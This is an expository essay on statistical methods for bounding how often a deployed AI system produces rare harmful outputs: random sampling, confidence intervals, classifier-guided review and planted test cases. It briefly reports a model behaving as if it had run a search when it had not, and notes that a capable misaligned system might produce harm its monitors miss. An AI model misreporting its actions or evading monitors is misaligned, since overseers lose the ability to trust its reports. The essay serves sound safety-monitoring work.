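# Bounding the frequency of rare harmful AI outputs from sampled or summarised monitoring

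## What a bound on rare harmful outputs claims

Developers monitor AI systems after release for outputs that could do severe harm, such as usable instructions for a weapon. A widely used system produces far more than any team can read, so monitors examine part of the output or keep running counts, then infer the total number of harmful outputs from that evidence. They can give either a best guess or a bound, which is a limit that the true number does not pass if certain assumptions hold. A bound is more useful when the limit is tighter and the assumptions are more believable.

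### Why small rates matter at scale

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a system that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. Some days bring two or three and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day falls short of certainty. If the outputs are independent, it is

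1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

The paper's footnote treats the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to the expected count, which is 1. This approximation is accurate only when the expected count is far below one. Over a week, the chance reaches 99.9%.

Tests before release rarely reveal such a rate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that evaluations use thousands of examples, while deployments may handle billions of queries a day. A test of 5,000 prompts has about a 0.5% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure. Angell and colleagues found that testing one answer per request can also miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely continuation at every step. When the researchers sampled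 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The models were small and the requests were chosen to be harmful, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary traffic.

### Terms and a running example

We can compare monitoring methods using a hypothetical month in which a system produces 100 million outputs, 50 of them harmful. The monitor does not know how many are harmful.

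| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | An output that meets a stated definition of severe harm, whether or not any monitor notices it | Any of the 50 |
| N | Number of outputs in the period | 100,000,000 |
| H | Number of the N outputs that are harmful | 50 |
| p | Probability that a future output is harmful | Unknown; H/N is one in two million |
| n and f | Number of outputs sampled, and the sampling fraction n/N | For instance 1,000,000 and 1% |
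| Monitor | Whatever examines outputs: a human reviewer, a classifier or a language model | A reviewer reading the sample |
| Flag | A monitor's verdict that an output is harmful, which may be wrong | A reviewer's mark on one output |
| Key | The label under which a tally counts an output | A harm category, an account or a recurring phrase |
| Certified bound | An upper limit on H or p that follows from the observations and stated assumptions, with certainty or at a stated confidence | "At most 300 harmful outputs" |

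The invented rate comes to 0.05 per 100,000 outputs, which is low compared with published measurements. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used automated graders to measure misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5, the measured rates for nine kinds of disallowed content ranged from 0.1 per 100,000 replies (extremism) to 69.4 (sexual content).

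The probability p refers to all of the system's traffic, across all users and all the ways they phrase their requests. Some research uses the same letter for something narrower. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and consider how often the model's randomness leads to a harmful reply. A bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts, even similar ones. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹² for one wording of a demeaning request, and at 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

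### Estimates, upper bounds and lower bounds

Suppose the monitor draws 1,000,000 outputs at random from the invented month and a reviewer judges each one correctly. The sample holds 1% of the month's outputs, so it contains 0.5 harmful outputs on average and has about a 60% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the natural estimate of H is zero, which is wrong. However, zero findings in n random draws also support a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Here that limit is about 300 harmful outputs in the month, well above the true 50.

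Meta makes the same switch from estimate to limit when it reports what share of views on Facebook and Instagram were of content that broke its rules. For common violations it publishes a range. For very rare ones its samples contain too few cases, so it publishes only an upper limit and says it cannot tell how far below that the true share is. Its example is a limit of 0.04%, or 4 views in 10,000, for terrorist propaganda. The same limit on the invented month would allow 40,000 harmful outputs. Meta also warns that such a limit can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in violations.

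The confidence level, written 1 − α, is 95% unless stated otherwise and describes the procedure used to compute the bound. Across all the samples the monitor might have drawn, the procedure has at most an α chance of giving a bound below the true value. The monitor cannot tell whether a particular bound is right.

A claim of safety needs an upper bound on H, while a lower bound is enough to show danger. The lower bound usually takes much less work to establish, because one confirmed harmful output proves that H is at least 1, whatever the rest of the log contains. Proving that H is zero requires checking every output in the log.

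Nazeri and colleagues use this asymmetry for their fixed prompt. They trace some of the model's possible replies and add up the probabilities the model assigns to the harmful ones. The sum cannot exceed the true probability, because any harmful replies they did not trace would only add to it. If the search misses many harmful replies, the bound is low but still valid. In one of their two demonstrations, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower bound was zero. A small lower bound is no reassurance, since the true probability may be far above it.

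### The logged count and the future probability

H and p measure different things, though reports on AI safety often switch between them. A regulator asking how many users received dangerous instructions in September needs H, while a developer deciding whether to keep the system running in October needs p.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming drew this distinction for industry and agriculture. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) called a study "enumerative" if it aims to find how many units in a given collection belong to some class, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to settle a price. He called it "analytic" if it aims to decide what to do about the process that made the collection, as in trials of wheat varieties or drugs. To tell them apart, he imagined examining every unit, which would answer the enumerative question, subject to the limits of the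 method of examination, but leave the analytic one open. Deming (1941) had already made the point that even a complete examination of last month's production is only a sample of what the same machines would have produced under the same conditions.

In the running example, reading the whole log without mistakes gives H = 50 with no sampling error, but it does not determine p. If every output independently had the same chance of being harmful, a count of 50 could easily have come from a somewhat higher p, and the 95% upper limit on p is about 63 per 100 million. That limit applies to October only if October resembles September.

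Every bound on p depends on an assumption of this kind, which is explicit in the better ones. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next output shows a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. Their basic guarantee assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that inputs after release come from the same distribution. They extend the method to tests with a different mix of tasks, but only where the difference is known. The probability they bound may be much smaller than p, because it excludes every kind of failure already seen, which they reason a developer can fix or plan for.

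### Three ways to observe a stream

A monitor can read everything, read a sample, or keep a summary.

Reading every output loses no information in the log and gives an exact count of the outputs the monitor flags. Human reviewers would need about 1.7 million hours to read the 100,000,000 outputs in the running example at one minute each, so in practice software reads them. The software's mistakes then matter more than the sampling error that reading everything removes.

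A sample keeps the full text of n outputs and discards the rest. It supports conclusions about the rest only if the n outputs were chosen at random with known probabilities, which need not be equal. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes Pinterest's system, which draws a daily sample of content views and favours widely seen and high-risk material while keeping the resulting estimate unbiased. A language model then labels the sampled items.

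Summarised monitoring processes every output but keeps very little information about each one. A frequency summary is a small data structure that counts outputs by key and saves memory by merging or dropping some of the counts, so it can only estimate how often a given key occurred. Nobody can recover the original text from it, and a harm has no count of its own unless someone defined a key for it. A language model can instead write a prose summary, which preserves more of the meaning but has no built-in limit on how much it omits.

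Some frequency summaries have one-sided error, meaning that they err in only one known direction. Suppose that all 50 harmful outputs fall under one key. A summary that never underestimates, such as Count-Min, might report 70, which shows that there were at most 70. A summary that never overestimates, such as Misra–Gries, might report 20, which shows that there were at least 20. Someone claiming that harm is rare needs an upper bound, while someone claiming that it is common needs a lower bound. A summary that may undercount can still support a claim that harm is rare if there is a proven limit on the undercount, because adding that limit to the estimate gives an upper bound.

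These guarantees apply only to what the tally counts. If it counts flags and the monitor misses half of the harmful outputs, an estimate that is never below the number of flags can still be well below H.

### Where a bound can fail

Williams and colleagues registered a bound before looking at their results and wrote down its assumptions, so it shows most of the weak points of such bounds. They audited about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic from a two-week window after the release of GPT-5.4, looking for kinds of misaligned behaviour missing from their existing list. If no new kind turned up ten times or more, they would conclude at 95% confidence that none occurred at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 or higher. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size, so fewer than ten appearances would be very unlikely. The audit found no new kind. At the scale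 of the running example, any single new kind could still occur nearly 2,860 times under this bound.

A bound can fail when the monitored data leaves out some outputs. The study covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. Meta's measurements cover surfaces that account for more than 90% of views, but omit private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Survey statisticians call the list from which they sample a frame, and Deming's *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) treats the frame's coverage as a question to settle early in any survey. If the log in the running example omitted 5% of the traffic, all 50 harmful outputs could lie in that 5%, and no calculation on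 the remaining 95% would reveal them.

The second source of failure is an unlucky sample, which is the only one the confidence level measures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. It has about a 10% chance of appearing. A larger sample reduces this risk. Each new kind of behaviour adds another chance of an unlucky sample, so their registered bound also needed a guess at how many new kinds might exist. They assumed no more than ten.

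A larger sample does not reduce the monitor's errors. The registered bound assumes that the audit would recognise every new kind of behaviour present ten times or more. The evidence for this assumption comes from one earlier case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit would have caught this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Meta may assign two people to review a sampled view, with a third to settle disagreements. Angell and colleagues raise the harder possibility that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that its judges fail to detect. In the running example, a monitor that reads every output but flags only 80% of the harmful ones (its recall) would report 40 harmful outputs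 when there were 50, and the report would look like an exact count.

Rates of harmful output also change over time. In the ChatGPT measurements, extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5 to 2.0 under GPT-5.1, 0.8 under GPT-5.2 and 4.6 under GPT-5.4. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. However, OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during the same periods, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A limit on H for a past month remains valid despite these changes, but a limit on p may not.

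Deming met the same difficulty when an airline wrote to assure him that nine new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover every future condition. From then on he required the engineers on a project to specify in advance the range of stress their tests would cover, and told them the results held only within that range. Someone who reports a bound on p can likewise state the model version, users and kinds of use for which they expect it to hold.

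## Random sampling: how many outputs must be read

A random sample can bound the frequency of harmful outputs with few assumptions. The monitor must give every output the same chance of selection. This section also assumes that the reviewer judges every output correctly, and the next section covers the mistakes real reviewers make. The bound depends on how many outputs the reviewer reads, how many of those are harmful, and the confidence level.

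### The bound after a clean sample

Suppose each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n sampled outputs are harmless is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only an α chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher p. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. It distinguishes this kind of confidence from the probability that p is below the limit, which also depends on what one believed about p before the test.

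Taking logarithms turns the equation into n ln(1 − p) = ln α. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound on p is about −ln α/n. At 95% confidence, ln α is ln 0.05 = −2.996, which gives a bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The bound is about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster in their own patients or who read reports of operations with no complications. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which warns that the result can overstate how common such an effect is. The upper limit depends only on the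 number of patients, so a trial of 300 gives the same limit of 1% for every side effect it did not observe, even an implausible one. Likewise, reading a million outputs gives a limit of 3 in a million for every kind of harm missing from the sample.

### When the sample contains harmful outputs

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to a sample with x harmful outputs, or "hits". Its upper limit is the value of p at which x hits or fewer would have only an α chance:

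Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = α.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The lower limit is the value of p at which x hits or more would have only an α chance:

Σ (k = x to n) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) = α.

A two-sided interval gives both limits and replaces α with α/2 in each equation, so that the two chances of error add up to α. When x is zero, the first sum has a single term and becomes the zero-hit equation. When x is one, the sum has two terms and the equation is very nearly e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, where m = np is the expected number of hits. The solution is m = 4.74.

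The table gives upper limits for a large sample. The last three columns convert the rates for a sample of 1,000,000 into expected harmful outputs per 100 million.

| Hits | 95% upper bound on p | Estimate per 100 million | 95% upper bound per 100 million | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0 | 300 | 369 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 100 | 474 | 557 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 200 | 630 | 722 |
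| 5 | 10.51/n | 500 | 1,051 | 1,167 |

Each hit raises the bound but lowers the ratio of the bound to the estimate. The bound is nearly five times the estimate after one hit and about twice the estimate after five.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which causes some confusion when there are no hits. *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, in the GraphPad Prism manual, explains that a "95%" interval then has 97.5% confidence. Its lower limit is zero, which cannot be too high, so only the upper limit can be wrong. Two analysts with the same clean sample can therefore report "95%" upper limits of 3.00/n (one-sided) and 3.69/n (two-sided), a difference of 23%. Nazeri and colleagues use the larger figure in their work on single prompts.

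### Choosing an interval for rare events

Introductory statistics courses usually teach a simpler interval, the Wald interval, which relies on a normal approximation. It takes the observed rate x/n, written p̂, and adds and subtracts a margin:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no hits, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, which would mean that harmful outputs never occur. In the running example, a sample of 1,000,000 contains no hits about 60% of the time, so this nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 39% of the time. With one hit, its lower limit is negative and its upper limit is 2.96/n, roughly half the Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 5.57/n.

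McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated the coverage of several intervals, meaning how often each contains the true rate. For an event with a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 600, the Wald interval's coverage was 5.8%, roughly the chance that such a sample contains any event at all. A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only when the expected number of hits is at least 5, or more cautiously 10. At the running example's rate of 5 in 10 million, that means reading at least 10 or 20 million outputs.

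McGrath and Burke compared the Wald and Clopper–Pearson intervals with two compromises, the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, which both pull the estimate away from zero. The 95% Agresti–Coull interval adds about two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses to the data before applying the Wald formula. To compare the intervals fairly at low rates, they express the margin of error as a share of p, because a margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for a rate of one in a million. They recommend a margin of between 10% and 50% of p.

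By that measure, estimating a rare rate requires a very large sample. For p of one in a million and a margin of 40%, they calculated sample sizes of 24 million for the Wald interval, 25 million for Wilson, 26 million for Agresti–Coull and 34 million for Clopper–Pearson. In their aviation case study, 23 recorded accidents and incidents in 21.6 million departures in 2021 gave a rate of 1.1 per million, with a margin of about 40%. The Wald margin, as a share of the estimate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of hits, so a margin of 50% takes about 15 hits, or about 31 million reads in the running example.

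Clopper–Pearson requires extra reading because it is conservative. Hits come in whole numbers, so no interval of this kind can have exactly 95% coverage at every rate. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95%, and its coverage is often higher. For a rate of one in a million and samples of 7.5 to 25 million, McGrath and Burke found coverage between 95.1% and 97.7% for Clopper–Pearson and between 93.7% and 96.4% for Wilson. They conclude that all four intervals perform similarly once the sample is large enough for a margin of 50% or less, and that Wilson is generally the best choice because it stays near 95% coverage with the smallest samples.

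Their advice suits someone estimating a rate, and they count coverage above the target as a fault, as well as coverage below it. For someone certifying an upper bound, only a bound below the true rate is a harmful error. With no hits in n outputs, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 2.71/n. If the true rate is just above that, 6.7% of samples will have no hits and so give a bound that is too low. Clopper–Pearson keeps the chance of a bound that is too low at or below 5% for every possible true rate, which makes it the safer choice for certification. But it can be very cautious. In the running example, a sample of 1,000,000 can never give a bound below 300 per 100 million, which is already above the true rate.

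### Counting within a finished log

The bounds so far apply to p. A bound on H can use the fact that the log holds a fixed number of outputs. ASTM's standard E2334 (2023), on samples without defects, treats the two cases separately. It uses the binomial distribution, as above, to bound the fraction of defective items a process produces. It uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, to bound the number of defective items in a finite lot.

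If the log contains H harmful outputs, the exact chance that a sample of n misses them all is

C(N − H, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − f)^H.

The approximation comes from following the harmful outputs instead of the sample. A sample that covers a fraction f of the log misses any particular harmful output with probability 1 − f, so it misses all H with probability of about (1 − f)^H. The exact chance is slightly lower, because each miss leaves fewer unread places for the remaining harmful outputs. Using the approximation therefore errs on the safe side. Setting it equal to α gives the bound:

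H is at most about ln α / ln(1 − f).

A 1% sample of the running example misses all 50 harmful outputs with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. If it does miss them, we can conclude with 95% confidence that H, the number of harmful outputs, is at most 2.996/0.01005, or about 298.

| Share of log read | Outputs read | Chance of missing all 50 | 95% bound on H after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
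| 0.1% | 100,000 | 95% | 2,994 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 60% | 298 |
| 5% | 5,000,000 | 7.7% | 58 |
| 10% | 10,000,000 | 0.5% | 28 |
| 50% | 50,000,000 | Below one in a trillion | 4 |
| 95% | 95,000,000 | Below one in a trillion | 0 |

In the 10% row, a clean sample would give an incorrect bound of 28, but only about one draw in 200 would be clean.

For a fixed sampling fraction, the upper limit on H barely depends on the size of the log. A clean 1% sample of a log with only 10,000 outputs certifies that H is at most 293, almost the same as for 100 million. If the log grows while the number of reads stays the same, the limit on the count rises because the limit on the rate doesn't change. A million clean reads from a log of 10 billion limit the rate to 3 in a million, which allows about 30,000 harmful outputs. A developer whose traffic doubles must read twice as many outputs to certify the same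 limit on the count.

The bound on H also holds however the harmful outputs arose. The calculation is the same even if one user prompted all 50 in a single afternoon, because the only randomness is in drawing the sample. The bound on p, however, assumes that outputs are independent, which a later section examines.

If a sample from a finite log contains hits, the monitor can still bound H by testing each possible value and ruling it out if it would give at most a 5% chance of seeing so few hits. For a 1% sample of the running example, the largest value not ruled out is 298 after no hits, 472 after one and 627 after two. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) uses a two-sided version of this procedure. For each possible H, the method finds the shortest range of sample counts with at least a 95% chance, then keeps every H whose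 range includes the observed count. After some adjustments, the resulting intervals have the smallest possible average size, and the paper provides software to compute them.

Simple formulas can perform badly when the event is rare. George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, collects and tightens several of them, choosing forms that people can apply easily. One gives a 95% margin around the estimate of H as

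N √((N − n + 1) ln(2/0.05) / (2nN)).

For a 1% sample of the running example, this margin is about 135,000 harmful outputs, roughly 450 times the exact bound after a clean sample. The formula must hold for any proportion of harmful outputs, including one half, where samples vary most, so it is no tighter when harm is rare. George also gives a sharper inequality, which for a clean sample reduces to (1 − p)^n, the starting point of the zero-hit bound. It is harder to use, and George notes that people apply the looser version far more often.

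### Certifying that there were none

The last row of the table follows from the case where the log contains exactly one harmful output. A random sample of a fraction f of the log misses that output with probability 1 − f, so a monitor who declares the log free of harm after every clean sample will be wrong with that probability. The confidence in such a declaration can therefore be no higher than f. Wright (1990) proved this result in *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample*, intending it to help statisticians resist clients who want to declare an entire lot free of defects after one clean sample.

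A 1% sample with no harmful outputs thus gives only 1% confidence that H is zero. Reaching 95% confidence takes 95 million reads in the running example, or nearly 1.6 million hours at one minute each. Even the weaker claim that there was at most one harmful output requires reading about 78% of the log at the same confidence.

Veterinary scientists face the same limit when a country wants to prove that its herds are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof is impossible, so scientists choose a level of infection to rule out and calculate the chance that a survey would have missed infection at that level.

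A monitor can plan a sample in the same way. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 harmful outputs, it must read a fraction f of the log, where (1 − f)^50 = 0.05. This gives 5.8% of the log, or 5.8 million outputs. Election auditors also need to know how many items to check to detect a given number of bad ones. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest, 2007) derives a simple upper limit on that sample size.

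### The chance of obtaining a certificate

A bound that requires a sample with no harmful outputs is useful only if such a sample is likely. Suppose a developer wants to certify that p is below 5 in 10 million. By the rule of three, the developer would have to read 3/(5 × 10⁻⁷), or about 6 million, outputs and find none harmful. At one minute each, this would take 100,000 hours, and a single harmful output would make the attempt fail.

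The chance of no hits is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). If the true rate equals the target, this is 5%, as the confidence level requires. A system with half the target rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the expected number of hits must be about 0.105, compared with 2.996 at the target rate, so the true rate must be about 28 times lower than the target, or 1.8 in 100 million. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a system misses its target, since even a system with a tenth of the target rate fails about a quarter of the time.

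Allowing a few harmful outputs in the sample makes a system that meets the target less likely to fail by chance, but reviewers must read more outputs. The table shows how many they must read to certify the same target for each number of harmful outputs allowed.

| Hits allowed | Outputs to read | How far the true rate must be below the target for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 million | 28 times |
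| 1 | 9.5 million | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 12.6 million | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 21.0 million | 3.3 times |

The developer must choose the number of allowed hits before reading begins. Suppose the developer plans to allow none, but will read on to 9.5 million outputs under the one-hit rule if the first 6.0 million contain one hit. A system whose rate equals the target then has a 7.6% chance of passing.

*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* reports that audit clients balk at the cost of samples this large or find them excessive, and that an audit's goals sometimes conflict with its budget. The paper mentions that tolerating more defects or accepting less confidence reduces the sample. Dropping from 95% to 90% confidence cuts the developer's 6.0 million reads to 4.6 million, while doubling the tolerated rate halves the original 6.0 million.

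Some target rates are too low to demonstrate in practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might aim for one fatality in 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles without a death. In 2020, Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

### Using what the developer already knows

These calculations ignore any evidence the developer had before sampling. Bayesian statistics includes it through a prior, a probability distribution describing earlier beliefs about p. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that the prior matters especially when a sample contains no harmful outputs, because different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. It also warns that cautious 95% limits can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a developer might treat ten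 harms it has never seen as if each occurred at its limit of 3 in a million, and assign reviewers to them instead of to a harm already observed at 5 in a million.

Choosing a full prior is difficult, and with few or no failures in the data the answer depends heavily on the choice. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and their method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that p is at most 1 in 100 million. The least favourable prior puts that 80% exactly at 1 in 100 million and the other 20% just above the target of 5 in 10 million. About 3.2 million clean reads would then raise the probability that p is below the target to 95%, roughly half as many as the rule of three requires. A developer who starts out only 50% sure would need 6.0 million, the same as under the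 rule of three.

The value of the method therefore depends on the evidence for the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for a car, this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by established methods. A developer without comparable evidence has no basis for claiming the 80% and still has to read the 6 million outputs.

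## Using an imperfect classifier to choose what is reviewed

A reviewer reading the running example at random would get through two million outputs, on average, for each harmful one. Developers therefore often let a classifier choose most of what people read:

1. The classifier gives every output a risk score and flags those above a threshold.
2. People read the flagged outputs and count the harmful ones.
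3. People also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, looking for harm the classifier missed.

Suppose 50 of 100 million outputs are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 45 of the harmful outputs, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Only one flag in about 2,200 is correct, and reviewing every flagged output takes nearly 1,700 hours at one minute each. The other five harmful outputs are among the 99.9 million it did not flag. A lower threshold might catch some of them, but it would also produce more false flags, about a million if the false-positive rate rose to 1%.

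### Estimating the total from both groups

Survey statisticians call the flagged and unflagged outputs "strata". The stratified estimator multiplies the harmful share of each stratum's sample by the size of the stratum, then adds the results:

Ĥ = Σ N_h × (x_h / n_h).

Here N_h is the number of outputs in stratum h, n_h is the number that people read, and x_h is the number of those that are harmful. Reviewers read every flagged output, so the flagged stratum adds 45 to the estimate. If they also read 100,000 unflagged outputs, each of these represents about 999. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the 100,000 is harmful, which gives an estimate of 45. If one is harmful, the estimate rises to 1,044. The average estimate over all possible samples is 50, the true total, so the estimator is unbiased.

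*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method to reduce the work of measuring a platform's recall. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because a person makes the final decision on each sampled item. In the running example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 71, compared with about 158 for a uniform sample of 200,000 outputs, which takes the same amount of reading.

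### Sampling at unequal rates

A monitor can also use the scores directly, giving riskier outputs a higher chance of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for the unequal chances. If π_i is the probability that output i enters the sample, then

Ĥ = Σ 1/π_i, summed over the harmful outputs in the sample.

A harmful output with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection counts as 1,000 if selected and zero otherwise, so it contributes one on average. If reviewers read every flagged output and sample the rest uniformly, the formula reduces to the stratified estimator. The formula fails if any harmful output has no chance of selection. A later section covers similar reweighting for newly generated outputs.

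Pinterest's system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, samples items with weights based on their views multiplied by their risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected, and it gives items without a score a typical one. For the same number of labels, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations as when it sampled by views alone.

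Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Pinterest's researchers raised the risk score to the fourth power before using it as a weight. A fifth of the sampled items then broke the rules, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few items with very low selection probabilities dominated the estimate. When they instead made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63% and the bias stayed within 0.3%.

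### Why finding more harm can certify less

The zero-hit bound from the previous section also applies to the unflagged outputs. If reviewers read 100,000 of them and find no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound on the number of harmful outputs the classifier missed is about 2,990. Adding the 45 harmful outputs already found gives a bound on H of about 3,000, twice the bound from a uniform sample of similar size with no hits.

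| | Flags plus 100,000 unflagged outputs | Uniform sample |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | About 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful outputs found, on average | 45 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 71 | 158 |
| 95% bound on H if the random sample is clean | About 3,000 | About 1,500 |

The bound depends on the share of unflagged outputs that reviewers read. Half of the reading goes to flagged outputs, which make up only 0.1% of the log, so reviewers read 0.1% of the rest instead of 0.2%. They know that the classifier caught 45 harmful outputs, but not whether it caught 45 of 50 or 45 of 3,000. The estimate is more precise because only five harmful outputs are unflagged, but reviewers do not know this, so they cannot use it in the bound.

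If the bound is the main concern, reviewers can read fewer flags. Suppose they read 10,000 flagged outputs and find five harmful ones, then read 190,000 unflagged outputs and find none. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each stratum, H is at most about 113 in the flagged stratum and 1,940 in the unflagged stratum, or about 2,050 in total. However, about 40 of the harmful outputs that the classifier caught would go unread, so this is a poor choice for a developer who wants to act on them.

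When an output's chance of being selected for review depends on its score, a bound that assumes nothing about the classifier must allow for all the harmful outputs being among those least likely to be selected. If the lowest-scoring outputs each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of selection, a sample with no harmful outputs bounds H only at about 30,000, however many high-scoring outputs people read.

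### Mistakes by reviewers

These calculations assume that reviewers judge every output correctly. If they recognise only 90% of the harmful outputs they read, the chance that a harmful output is both sampled and recognised is 0.9 times the sampling fraction. Using this lower figure raises the limit on missed outputs from about 2,990 to about 3,320. Reviewers' false alarms make the bound too high, but a second reading can correct many of them.

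*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* compares human and language-model reviewers against labels from policy specialists in two policy areas. A majority vote of three people had a recall about 3 percentage points higher than a single person's and a false-positive rate 1.3 to 1.9 points lower. A majority vote of three language-model judgements had a recall 5.0 points below a single person's in one area and 0.4 points below in the other. Individual models' recall ranged from 14 points below a single person's to 8 points above.

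Some of the models had false-positive rates 2.7 percentage points below the single reviewer's, so that reviewer must have marked at least 2.7% of the harmless test items as harmful. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly mark about 2.7 million outputs in the running example. The rate in practice may be much lower, because ordinary traffic probably contains a smaller share of borderline cases than such a test.

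Experts can also disagree about what counts as harmful, and reviewing more outputs does not settle such disagreements. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies on subjects such as psychosis and suicide were desirable, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%.

### Measuring recall with planted cases

If the monitor knew the classifier's recall, it could infer the total from the 45 harmful outputs it caught. A developer can measure recall by planting outputs known to be harmful among those the classifier scores, then counting how many it flags. Suppose it catches 30 of 30. The lower limit on recall is the value r at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

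r³⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 0.905.

Dividing 45 by 0.905 gives an estimate for H of about 50. H could be higher, because the classifier may by chance have caught a smaller share of the month's real cases than its recall. The monitor therefore uses as its upper bound the largest H for which the chance of catching 45 or fewer is still above 5%. At a recall of 90.5%, that is 54.

The recall limit may be too high, or the classifier may have caught unusually few of the harmful outputs. The chance of at least one of these errors is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the bound of 54 holds with only 90% confidence. For 95% confidence, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of each error. The recall limit then falls to 88.4%, and the bound on H rises to 57.

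If the classifier catches all 30 planted cases, the bound falls from about 3,000 to 57. A clean uniform sample would need about 5 million reads to reach a similar figure. But a classifier with a true recall of 90% has only about a 4% chance of catching all 30. On average it catches 27, which supports a recall of at least 73% and limits H to about 72.

### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

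The bound from planted cases assumes that the classifier catches real harmful outputs at least as often as planted ones, and that the catches are independent. The main argument for relying on planted cases is the amount of reading needed to measure recall on real ones. Reviewers would have to find harmful outputs that the classifier missed, and in the running example they would need to read an average of about 20 million unflagged outputs to find one.

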